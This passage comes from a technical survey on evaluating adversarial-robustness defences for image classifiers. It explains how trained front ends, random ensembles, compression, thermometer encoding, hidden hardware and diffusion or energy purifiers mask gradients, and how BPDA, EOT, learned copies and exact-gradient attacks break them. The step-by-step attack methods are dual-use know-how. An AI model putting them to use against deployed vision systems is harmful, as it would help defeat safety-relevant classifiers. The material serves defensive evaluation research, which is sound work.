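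The remaining reason is that attacks bypassing the front end succeed. This is the most direct evidence, because each success is an image within the perturbation budget that the complete system misclassifies. The Square Attack also finds such images for most of the single models in the table.

The gradient-free results also suggest that the front end adds almost no real protection. On all 14 combinations, accuracy under the Square Attack and finite-difference PGD was within four points of its value without the front end. Finite-difference PGD was weak against the ImageNet vision transformer, which kept 62% accuracy with the front end and 60% without it. To save computation, the attack moved 320 pixels together for each slope it estimated, and it took only ten steps.

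Boytsov and colleagues then checked whether a numerical fault could explain the failure of the exact gradient. They recorded the gradients during 50 steps of PGD against a ResNet-152 on each dataset, with and without the front end. None of the gradients was infinite or undefined. Only 10–30% of their entries were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, whereas nearly all the entries in Brendel and Bethge's saturated network were exactly zero. However, the front end made the distribution of entries more uneven and shifted its extremes by a factor of ten to a hundred.

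This front end therefore fits none of the three types of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Its masking comes from training, and Boytsov and colleagues found only one earlier case in which a special training procedure made a fully differentiable convolutional network more resistant to PGD. That case comes from *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) and involves networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the result. The extra resistance appeared only on MNIST, and only where accuracy was already low.

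### Why the identity works better than the true derivative

The front end can be written as g(x) = x + r(x), where r is the correction that the convolutional layers compute. Its Jacobian is the identity plus R, the Jacobian of the correction. If v is the classifier's own gradient, the full gradient is

Jᵀv = v + Rᵀv

The skip connection passes v back to the input unchanged, but the attacker receives only the sum v + Rᵀv. If the correction is steep, Rᵀv can outweigh v and determine most of the sum's signs.

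A correction can be steep and still be small. Suppose that r never changes any pixel value by more than η, and that the attacker ignores it and adds δ = ε · sign(v). The change reaching the classifier is δ + r(x + δ) − r(x). The two corrections can differ by at most 2η at any pixel, so to first order in the classifier the loss rises by at least

(ε − 2η)‖v‖₁

With ε = 8/255 and, for illustration, η = 1/255, the attacker keeps at least three quarters of the effect the same perturbation would have on the unprotected classifier. The formula does not include the slope of r, so an attack with the identity gradient works whenever the front end's output stays close to its input, however misleading the front end's derivative is.

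Boytsov and colleagues relied on this closeness in their attack. They took the classifier's gradient at the unprocessed image x instead of at g(x), which makes the attack almost the same as one that skips the front end. Skipping the front end was the weak test against the G-filter, because the identity approximates a heavy blur poorly.

The same bound suggests why following the exact gradient fails. Each corrected value depends on many input pixels, so tiny coordinated changes to them could swing the correction from one extreme to the other. PGD would follow Rᵀv and find those changes, but they can add no more than 2η‖v‖₁ to the loss, a quarter of the full effect in the example above. The attack could then stay near a local peak, as it does on the rippled front end, without making the larger move along sign(v).

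This mechanism is an inference from the equations, but several measurements fit it. Finite-difference PGD, which averages out some of the fastest variation by measuring slopes over a small but finite distance, succeeded on CIFAR-10 with far fewer steps than the exact attack. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, which may carry it over some of the local peaks, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks did more damage than ordinary PGD, especially on ImageNet. A steep correction would also produce the unusually large gradient entries. A more direct test would record how the loss changes with distance along the exact gradient and along v.

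### Random ensembles defeat the remaining attacks

AutoAttack normally includes the Square Attack, so a standard evaluation would have shown that the single models above are vulnerable. Boytsov and colleagues found that simple randomization blocks this attack too. They combined three models into an ensemble that picks one at random each time it makes a prediction or computes a gradient.

The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show what each ingredient contributes.

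| System | PGD | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | PGD with identity gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no front end | 0 | 1 | 3 | not run |
| One model with front end | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random ensemble, no front ends | 2 | 76 | 66 | not run |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but has no effect on the gradient-free attacks. The random choice of model does the reverse.

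Randomness hurts gradient-free attacks because they work by comparing outputs. The Square Attack changes part of the image and keeps the change if the loss rises. When each query goes to a different model, the loss can rise just because the second model has a higher loss on that image, and the attack then keeps a useless change. It also records an unusually high loss that later, better changes may not exceed. Small discrepancies affect finite differences even more, because the method divides the change in loss by the distance moved. If two models' losses differ by 0.1 and the attacker compares points 0.02 apart, that difference alone adds an error of 5 to the estimated slope. Repeating each query many times and averaging the results would reduce the noise but require many more queries.

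An exact gradient does not have this problem because it comes from one model at a time. Boytsov and colleagues were surprised that PGD broke the ordinary ensembles without averaging. They concluded that PGD could find perturbations that fooled all three models because the models shared an architecture. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues similarly concluded that most front ends that apply random transformations lack enough randomness to withstand even standard PGD.

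The ImageNet results suggest that very little variation between ensemble members is enough to disrupt the Square Attack. Ensembles without front ends did no better there than single models, probably because their three members were copies of the same downloaded network. When each member had its own front end, accuracy under the Square Attack rose from 2% to 48% for ResNet-18 and from 18% to 69% for the vision transformer. If the classifiers behind the front ends were also identical, the members differed only in the slightly different corrections their front ends made to the image.

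### How far AutoAttack can be wrong

On CIFAR-10, the highest AutoAttack scores came from classifiers that had undergone adversarial training before Boytsov and colleagues added the front end. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255. The "gradient attacks" column shows accuracy after AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and the next column shows accuracy after the Square Attack as well. The last column shows accuracy when the attacker runs Auto-PGD on the classifier alone and passes the result through the complete system.

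| Classifier's training budget | System | Clean | Gradient attacks | Plus Square Attack | Attack skipping the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | One model | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| | Random ensemble | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | One model | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| | Random ensemble | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | One model | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| | Random ensemble | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

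For the first ensemble, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Boytsov and colleagues repeat the 90.8% and 18.2% figures in the final version of the study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

AutoAttack also ranked the three ensembles in the wrong order, giving the highest score to the one with the weakest adversarial training and the lowest to the one with the strongest. The attack that skips the front end reversed this ranking.

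FAB, the third gradient attack in AutoAttack, did not fool the single models on any image that both versions of Auto-PGD had missed. Croce and Hein had presented FAB as resistant to gradient masking. It avoids softmax saturation by using score differences, but its gradients still pass through the front end, which can make them misleading.

Under AutoAttack, the best ensembles built from ordinary classifiers reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. The leading scores at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, were 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. The confidence intervals are too wide to say that the ensembles would have come first on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and RobustBench does not accept randomised models like these. The attack with the identity gradient reduced the ensembles' accuracy to at most 5%.

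But researchers may still run AutoAttack on a randomised defence themselves, as Boytsov and colleagues did. The package then recommends its version for randomised models in a printed warning that Boytsov and colleagues consider easy to miss. That version averages 20 gradients at each step but omits the Square Attack, so they added it back for their tests. A model can also be random by accident. In PyTorch, a common software library, a network left in training mode may keep switching off units at random when it makes predictions.

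To test whether random ensembles defeat AutoAttack in general, they built some without front ends. Each contained three adversarially trained networks with different architectures, so that a perturbation for one was less likely to work on the others. Against these ensembles, PGD without gradient averaging overestimated robustness. For networks trained at 2/255, it left the ensemble with 64% accuracy, although the members attacked separately kept only 30% on average. AutoAttack left 29%. At the two larger training budgets, AutoAttack also left accuracy slightly below the members' average. Averaging gradients therefore worked despite the random choice of model, as long as each model's gradient was informative. With the front ends, all the gradients AutoAttack averaged were misleading.

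Averaged gradients may not always be enough, even though AutoAttack succeeded on those ensembles. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that ensembles which looked robust under an adaptive version of PGD were vulnerable to an attack designed for them.

How much the front-end ensembles protect a system in practice depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who can only query the system gets noisy answers, but one who has the classifiers can skip the front ends without knowing anything about them. The second kind of attacker is quite plausible, because many designers start from a public classifier, and Boytsov and colleagues used readily available ones for ImageNet.

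### What training does to the front end

It is still unclear how such brief training produces so much masking. Part of the reason may be that no other change to the front end would have lowered the training loss more. The bound given earlier shows that a correction much smaller than the perturbation cannot make a vulnerable classifier robust, but such a correction can mislead the PGD attack that generates the training images. Tramèr and colleagues described a similar shortcut in networks trained against one-step attacks. PGD usually prevents this shortcut when the whole network is trained, as in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Freezing the classifier may bring it back. One could test this by repeating the training without freezing the classifier's weights.

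The speed of the effect is harder to explain. With an optimiser such as Adam, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate or less. About 400 updates, a typical epoch on CIFAR-10, would move a weight by no more than about 0.0004. Either many tiny changes add up across the layers, or the front end's gradient was already misleading before adversarial training began. Attacking the system before, during and after that epoch would distinguish between these explanations.

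It is also unclear why adversarial training of the classifier strengthens the masking. AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered the accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with front ends by 12 to 30 points, but lowered that of the adversarially trained ones by less than 3 points. The Square Attack also did less damage to the adversarially trained classifiers, but some of that difference reflects real robustness, since they also kept more accuracy when the attacker skipped the front end.

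## Front ends that cannot be differentiated: attacks with substitute gradients

The front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained has an exact but misleading gradient. Rounding, JPEG compression and many other front ends have no useful gradient, so an attacker must supply a substitute to run FGSM or PGD. Athalye and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

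### How BPDA works

BPDA keeps the real front end g and replaces only its derivative. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Pass the current image x through the real front end and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the classifier's input. This gives v, the classifier's gradient at g(x).
3. Multiply v by the transposed Jacobian of a differentiable stand-in, where ordinary backpropagation would use the Jacobian of g.
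4. Move each pixel according to the sign of the result, return to the allowed region, and repeat from the new image.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function. Its derivative is 1, so the third step leaves v unchanged. The identity is a reasonable choice when g(x) is close to x, as it is for most denoisers and compressors.

Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. The gradient is then exact, but for a modified system that nobody has deployed, and the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at an input that the deployed classifier never receives. If the stand-in is the identity, replacing both passes is the same as skipping the front end.

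Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compared two attacks on JPEG preprocessing on ImageNet, using ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. A ResNet50 kept 65.7% accuracy when the attack skipped JPEG, but only 18.7% when the attack used BPDA, which applies JPEG on the forward pass and replaces it with the identity on the backward pass. Both attacks treat JPEG's derivative as 1, but BPDA takes the classifier's gradient at the compressed image, so the gradient reflects how much of the current perturbation survives compression.

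Attacks that use approximate gradients usually need more steps. Suppose PGD moves a pixel by 1/255 at a time within a budget of 8/255. If the gradient's sign is always right, the pixel reaches the limit in eight steps. If the sign is right only 60% of the time, independently at each step, the pixel gains a fifth of a step on average and needs about 40 steps. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot average out such errors. More steps don't help if the stand-in gives the same wrong sign every time. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a purifier, uses up to 200 steps with the identity stand-in because the gradient is approximate.

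### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman and colleagues, including Goodfellow, designed thermometer encoding to break the near-linear behaviour of neural networks, which Goodfellow had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value x with l binary digits, where digit k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. As with rounding, the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

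The designers tested the encoding with their own attack, which relaxes the choice between codes into a continuous one and then follows the gradient. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with ordinary training had 50% accuracy under this attack, while one adversarially trained against seven steps of it had 80%.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a clipped ramp as the stand-in for each digit:

ramp for digit k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

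For a pixel of 0.66, the ten ramp values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding them up gives the real code. The published formula rounds down, which would turn every digit into zero and must be a mistake. The ramp should be used only on the backward pass, because the classifier was trained on codes made of zeros and ones, and using the ramp on the forward pass would give it 0.06 in place of a 1.

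The ramp has a slope of 1 for every digit that is on and 0 for every digit that is off, so the substitute gradient for a pixel is the sum of the classifier's gradients for the digits that are on. This sum is a crude guide to how the attacker should change the pixel. For example, if the pixel is at 0.68, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can change only the seventh digit, by raising the pixel above 0.7. The ramp gives that digit no weight and full weight to six digits that cannot change. The attack may still work because the digits of one pixel tend to push the loss in the same direction, though nobody seems to have tested this.

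The attack worked. It cut the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than without the encoding. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that this network had trained against the designers' weaker attack and so had not adapted to a stronger one. The designers' own results had already shown a sign of this weakness, because adversarial examples made on a different network cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%.

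### Learned copies

For a more complicated front end, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate it and use the copy's derivative. Räber and colleagues did this for several image codecs, which compress and then rebuild the image. All except JPEG are neural networks with their own gradients. For JPEG, they used the gradient of a smooth relaxation of the compression. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255.

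| Codec | Clean | Skips the codec | Gradient through the codec | Identity stand-in | Learned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior is the clearest case of masking. Attacks using its own gradient did not lower accuracy, and replacing that gradient with random noise gave about the same result, but using the gradient of a learned copy lowered accuracy to 1%. For the last three codecs, the codec's own gradient gave the strongest attack of the four gradients.

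The codecs HiFiC and CRDR add plausible fine texture to the images they rebuild. Räber and colleagues argue that this realism provides genuine robustness, because high-realism codecs resisted attack better than low-realism ones and their loss surfaces were no rougher. But the high-realism version of CRDR lost much of its apparent robustness when PGD ran for longer, with accuracy falling from 36.1% after ten steps to 19.2% after 400. The low-realism version fell to 7.7%, though its clean accuracy was also much lower (46% compared with 62%). Adding CRDR also lowered the accuracy of all eleven adversarially trained classifiers they tested it with. Some of the protection for ordinary classifiers may be real, but these tests do not rule out a stronger attack.

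Learned copies can also be poor substitutes. The defence BaRT applies a random sequence of image transformations, such as blurs, crops and colour changes, and its designers evaluated it using learned copies. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and ran 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. The attack left 52.3% accuracy when it used mostly learned copies, and 36.5% when it used the identity in place of the transformations in the backward pass. It left 25.2% when it used exact derivatives for the differentiable transformations and learned copies for the rest.

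They suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of the copying network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. The copies were also trained on unmodified images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already changed. One bad copy in the sequence can also make the whole gradient inaccurate.

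An attack can sometimes succeed with only a partial gradient. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) examines defences against small, visible patches whose pixels an attacker may change by any amount. One defence uses thresholds to select suspicious regions, then smooths them. Backpropagating through the smoothing alone cut its accuracy from about 70% to around 10%. Using the identity as a stand-in on the backward pass had a similar effect on another defence, whose accuracy started at about 50%.

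No stand-in was best in all these tests. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and using the most damaging result for each image.

### Averaging over random transformations

If a front end transforms the image at random, a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead aims to raise the average loss over all the draws the defence might make. Writing t for a random draw of the transformation, the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients:

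∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)]

At each step, the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of 299 to 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 331 pixels at a random position. Its designers had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Instead of trying all 12,528 combinations of size and position, EOT samples new ones at every step, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a few patterns. At ε = 0.031, EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful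 only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

EOT combines easily with BPDA when a front end is both random and non-differentiable. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) describes such an attack on Shield, which compresses each part of the image at a JPEG quality chosen randomly from four levels. The attack uses a smooth approximation of JPEG and averages over the four levels. Shield also takes a majority vote among several networks. The vote has no useful gradient either, so the attack averages the networks' scores instead.

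Averaging gradients over random transformations, as EOT does, can still leave them too noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence entirely from differentiable random transformations, tuned it for robustness and attacked it with perturbations of up to 16/255. EOT left 70.8% accuracy, and AutoAttack combined with EOT left 85.5%. Their own attack, which uses a different loss and optimiser, left 6.3%. They attribute the improvement to less variable gradients. On CIFAR-10, their attack improved on EOT by only about four points, so how much EOT overestimates robustness depends heavily on the defence.

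*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, for diffusion-based purifiers, EOT's gradients have an average correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the random draw the defence used at test time. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because the attacker cannot know the draw in advance.

### JPEG, bit-depth reduction, total variation and quilting

The best-known results from BPDA and EOT concern the input transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the designers' favourable results on ImageNet, then adapted the attack to each transformation:

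- For JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, they used the identity stand-in.
- Cropping and rescaling are random but differentiable, so EOT was enough.
- Total variation minimisation and image quilting are random and non-differentiable, so they used EOT and BPDA together.

The attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and made the classifier choose a wrong class selected at random every time. It stayed within the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, a change equal to 1% of the image's magnitude. Athalye and colleagues also give this budget as a root-mean-square change per pixel, but write 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the table. The smaller value is probably correct, since 1% of a typical pixel value of about 0.5 is 0.005.

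These results are eight years old, and later tests support the same conclusion. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) produced targeted adversarial examples at 4/255 against Pixel Deflection, another non-differentiable front end. In 2025, Guesmi and Shafique found that BPDA with EOT reduced accuracy to 0% with JPEG compression on four networks, and to between 5% and 11% with BaRT. Their own defence kept 54–64% accuracy under the same kind of attack, but it works by making the gradients of different filters point in different directions, so a simple average of gradients may be a poor test of it.

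*GateDrain*, the September 2026 study of attacks that push images from a small model to a larger one in the cloud, tested a wider set of front ends on CIFAR-100. Its twelve settings were three JPEG qualities, three bit depths, three strengths of Gaussian noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and bit-depth reduction combined with the median filter. The small model keeps an image if the model's top two probabilities are at least 0.72 apart, so the attack is designed to narrow that gap.

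Without an attack, the system sent 46.3% of images to the cloud. An attack that ignored the front end raised this share to between 85.6% and 93%, with the lowest figure for JPEG at quality 50. The adaptive attack raised it to at least 99.8% in every setting. It used the identity as a stand-in for JPEG, bit-depth reduction and the median filter, and EOT with eight samples per step for noise and resizing. On clean images, the front ends lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

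These percentages measure how often the small model became unsure, not how often it was wrong. A model can be unsure and still rank the correct class first. The test was also easy for the attacker. Without a front end, a budget of 0.5/255 was enough to send nearly every image to the cloud, and the test allowed 8/255, sixteen times as much. The front ends may have raised the budget the attacker needed, but a test at a single budget can't show by how much.

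### Moving the image far from the original

Qiu and colleagues designed two front ends to defeat the identity stand-in. Both start with a form of JPEG compression. One then resizes and pads the image at random, and the other stretches and squeezes it over a random grid, which displaces pixels and drops some. As a result, the identity stand-in assigns many of the classifier's gradients to the wrong pixels.

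They tested the defence on 100 ImageNet images, using targeted attacks with a root-mean-square perturbation limit of 0.05. BPDA combined with EOT made the classifier output the target class for 7% of images with the grid version and 9% with the resizing version. These rates exclude other wrong answers. The same attacks reduced accuracy to 58% and 54%, respectively.

Qiu and colleagues then broke the defence themselves. They used EOT to compute gradients through the random step and the classifier, leaving out the compression, and tested each candidate image on the complete system until one worked. After 50 rounds, this attack succeeded on 40% of images with the grid version and 70% with the resizing version. After 10,000 rounds, which took about 20 hours, it succeeded on about 90% with either. They considered this too much computation to be practical and showed that extra rounds of compression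 slowed the attack. With three rounds of compression, it had not reached 50% success after 10,000 attempts. Athalye and colleagues had argued earlier that the computing time an attack needs should not count as robustness.

An attack that needs less computation probably exists. Once the random draw is fixed, resizing and distorting the image are resampling operations that the attacker can differentiate exactly. Only the compression needs a substitute gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test these front ends, but their strongest attack on the full version of BaRT combined exact and substitute gradients.

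### A front end hidden in hardware

All of these attacks require the attacker to run the front end, or at least to know what it does. In *Blind Pre-Processing* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2018), the defender hides the front end in logic circuits that only someone with a secret key can operate. The front end squashes pixel values with a tanh function, normalises them, rounds them to 15 levels and applies thermometer encoding. The attacker may know the classifier's weights, its gradients and the training method, but may not inspect or query the front end.

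Rakin and colleagues calculate that there are around 9 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys, but this does little to hide how the front end behaves, because they also let the attacker see the training data before and after preprocessing. The tanh function and the encoding treat each pixel separately, so a single MNIST image provides 784 examples of how the front end converts a pixel. An attacker could fit a curve to these and use its slope in BPDA.

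The reported results also cannot all reflect real robustness. On MNIST without adversarial training, the defence kept 95.5% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be right much more than a tenth of the time. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, one adversarially trained version scored 45.5% on clean images and 93.5% under attack. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Rakin and colleagues used the same attack as the original thermometer encoding paper, although results with BPDA had already shown that attack to be weak.

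Secret preprocessing can still make an attack harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a defender who changes the positions from which a file classifier reads its input bytes. This made attacks built on a single substitute model transfer much less often, but attackers who trained several substitutes and attacked them together succeeded more than 90% of the time.

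### An optical processor with an unknown matrix

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, relied on physics to keep the parameters secret. Their optical processor shines light through a material that scatters it and measures the brightness that comes out. This computes

m = |Ux|²

where x is a list of zeros and ones and U is a large matrix of random complex numbers. The material determines U, so even someone who takes over the computer cannot read it directly. The processor sits after the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, so it isn't strictly a front end, but it presents the attacker with the same problem. The designers could not backpropagate through it either. To train the layers before it, they passed back a random mixture of the network's output errors.

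Under PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the defended network was 20 to 40 points more accurate than an ordinary VGG-16. Cappelli and colleagues also tried BPDA, replacing the conversion to zeros and ones with a smooth function and U with a fresh random matrix. BPDA did no better than their training shortcut. But a fresh random matrix contains no information about U, so this tested an attacker who had not tried to learn how the processor behaves.

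Attacks that used only the network's outputs did not need U. Against a simulated version of the processor, at a budget of 8/256, the best of these attacks fooled the network on 70% of the CIFAR-10 images and 76% of the CIFAR-100 images that it had classified correctly. Without the processor, the attack always succeeded. The processor therefore provided some real protection, at least within the limit of 15,000 queries per image.

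An attacker with direct access to the processor can also estimate U by phase retrieval, which involves sending in known signals and measuring the results. For a matrix with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, Cappelli and colleagues report that this takes 72 minutes for an error of 32% and 19 hours for 8%. The processor in their white-box tests had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. By their scaling rule, retrieving its matrix would take about 12 seconds for an error of 32% and three minutes for 8%, although fixed overheads could make it slower.

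The successor, *ROPUST* (2021), acknowledges that hiding parameters alone does not provide as much robustness as adversarial training. It therefore replaces the final layers of adversarially trained networks with the optical processor. This raised the accuracy of nine such networks under AutoAttack with BPDA, which again used an unrelated random matrix for the substitute gradient.

*ROPUST* also includes phase-retrieval attacks. In an idealised version, the attacker knows some columns of the matrix to a chosen precision. Robustness dropped sharply once that knowledge passed a certain point, even when it was crude. A real retrieval algorithm reduced robustness only partly. The paper's explanation is that such algorithms look for a matrix that reproduces the processor's outputs, and this matrix may differ from the true one.

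That difference may matter less than it seems, because an attacker needs only a copy that behaves like the processor, not U itself. Multiplying a row of U by any complex number of magnitude 1 changes the matrix but does not change the outputs or their derivatives. In practice, the attack depends on how accurate the copy can be, and the *ROPUST* experiments may not have found the most accurate one.

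### Does secrecy count as robustness?

There is a reasonable case for counting it. Real attackers rarely know everything about a system, and Rakin and colleagues argue that the usual white-box assumption gives attackers too much freedom. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, and note that image quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know its exact details. Cryptography also depends on secrets. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The optical matrix resembles a key in that it is random and the defender can replace it by changing the wavelength of the light and retraining the layers after it.

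But a cryptographic key protects a message because a nearly correct key is useless, whereas attacks on neural networks can succeed with much more error. Rough knowledge of the optical matrix was enough in the idealised attack, and several imperfect substitutes were enough against the malware detector. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the parameters can search for adversarial inputs using the system's outputs, and Athalye and colleagues think any compelling threat model should allow such queries. Qiu and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle for the opposite purpose, to exclude attackers who don't know the defence.

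Hiding parameters makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove any of them. Defenders can reasonably report how many queries or hours the search takes, but they should measure robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the parameters, because the parameters may leak or the attacker may be able to estimate them. A defender can do this by simulating the hidden component and giving the attacker its parameters. *ROPUST* removed the defense's components one at a time in simulation and traced its added robustness against gradient attacks to the hidden parameters and the unusual training method.

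## Purifiers that run for many steps: how much the quality of the gradient matters

Unlike the optical processor, whose secret parameters made it hard to attack, a purifier can be hard to attack even when all its parameters are public, because its exact gradient takes a lot of memory and computing time. Evaluators have therefore often used an approximation. For three purifiers tested in 2026, switching from the usual approximation to the exact gradient lowered robust accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

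### How a purifier cleans an image

A purifier uses a model of natural images to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. An early example, PixelDefend, searched near the input for an image with a higher probability under a generative model. Another, Defense-GAN, looked for the closest image that a generator network could produce. *PurSAMERE* notes that Athalye and colleagues greatly reduced the accuracy of both with adaptive attacks.

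Later purifiers take many small steps. Energy-based purifiers use a network U that gives each image a number, called its energy, which is low for realistic images. Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + η · zₖ

Here η controls the step size and zₖ is fresh random noise. One such defence repeats this step 1,500 times.

Diffusion purifiers, such as DiffPure, add a lot of noise to the input and then remove it gradually, using a network that estimates the noise in an image. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the added noise dilutes the perturbation, and the denoising steps move the image back towards natural images. More noise dilutes the perturbation further, but it also erases details that determine the class, so the purifier may return a realistic image of a different class.

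The added noise alone does not erase the perturbation. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, about six times the perturbation's budget of 8/255 at any single pixel value. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, while the noise along that direction is typically about 0.2, so anyone who knows the direction can still easily detect the perturbation. The protection therefore depends on whether the denoising steps remove that pattern, and an attacker with good gradients can look for patterns that they leave in.

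### Why the gradient is hard to get

Backpropagating through one purification step requires the network's intermediate values, which take up far more memory than the image. Ordinary backpropagation stores these values for every step until the backward pass. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried this on an energy-based purifier and ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps, a tenth of the number the defence uses.

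Evaluators have found several ways around this limit. The DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time instead of storing every step, but gives only an approximate gradient. Other evaluators attacked a purifier with fewer steps, or used BPDA and treated the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass.

A purifier that draws new noise on each run computes a different function each time, so the attacker uses EOT to average gradients over several runs, which multiplies the computation. With 20 runs per attack step, 100 attack steps and 1,500 purification steps per run, attacking a single image takes three million purification steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

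The software can also omit part of the gradient without warning, especially when the purifier itself computes gradients, as energy-based purifiers do.

### CLIPure's missing graph

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) presents a purifier for CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP classifies an image by finding the caption whose embedding points in the most similar direction. CLIPure takes ten steps to make the image's embedding more typical. These steps happen inside the model and not on the pixels, but an attacker still has to differentiate through them. One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding towards that of the blank caption "a photo of a." The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model of embeddings.

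The CLIPure study first reported 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier defence. An appendix in a later version attributes this robustness to a mistake in the attack code.

Each purification step has the form

z ← z + η · ∇log p(z)

where z is the embedding and p(z) measures how typical it is. The step already contains a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. PyTorch can compute these only if it records the operations that produced the first gradient. That record is the second-order graph, and PyTorch builds it only when the programmer turns on an option called create_graph. The option was off. PyTorch therefore treated each gradient as a constant that did not depend on the image, and it raised no error.

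Zhang and colleagues then tested CLIPure with attacks that do not need the missing graph. Under the Square Attack at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 3% to 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.89% across 13 datasets under the Square Attack, but BPDA cut its accuracy to 0.1%. The Square Attack probably did less damage because CLIPure-Diff's outputs are random. Random outputs also disrupted that attack on Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles.

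The missing option may not fully explain the original result. If the software treats η · ∇log p(z) as a constant, the derivative of the step is still 1, so the attacker should get a gradient close to the identity stand-in's. Yet Zhang and colleagues give an identity stand-in as an example of how another defence avoids the problem. They write that backpropagation stopped at the purifier's output, which suggests another break in the computation graph. Repeating AutoAttack with the option on would help settle this, but the corrected figures come from other attacks.

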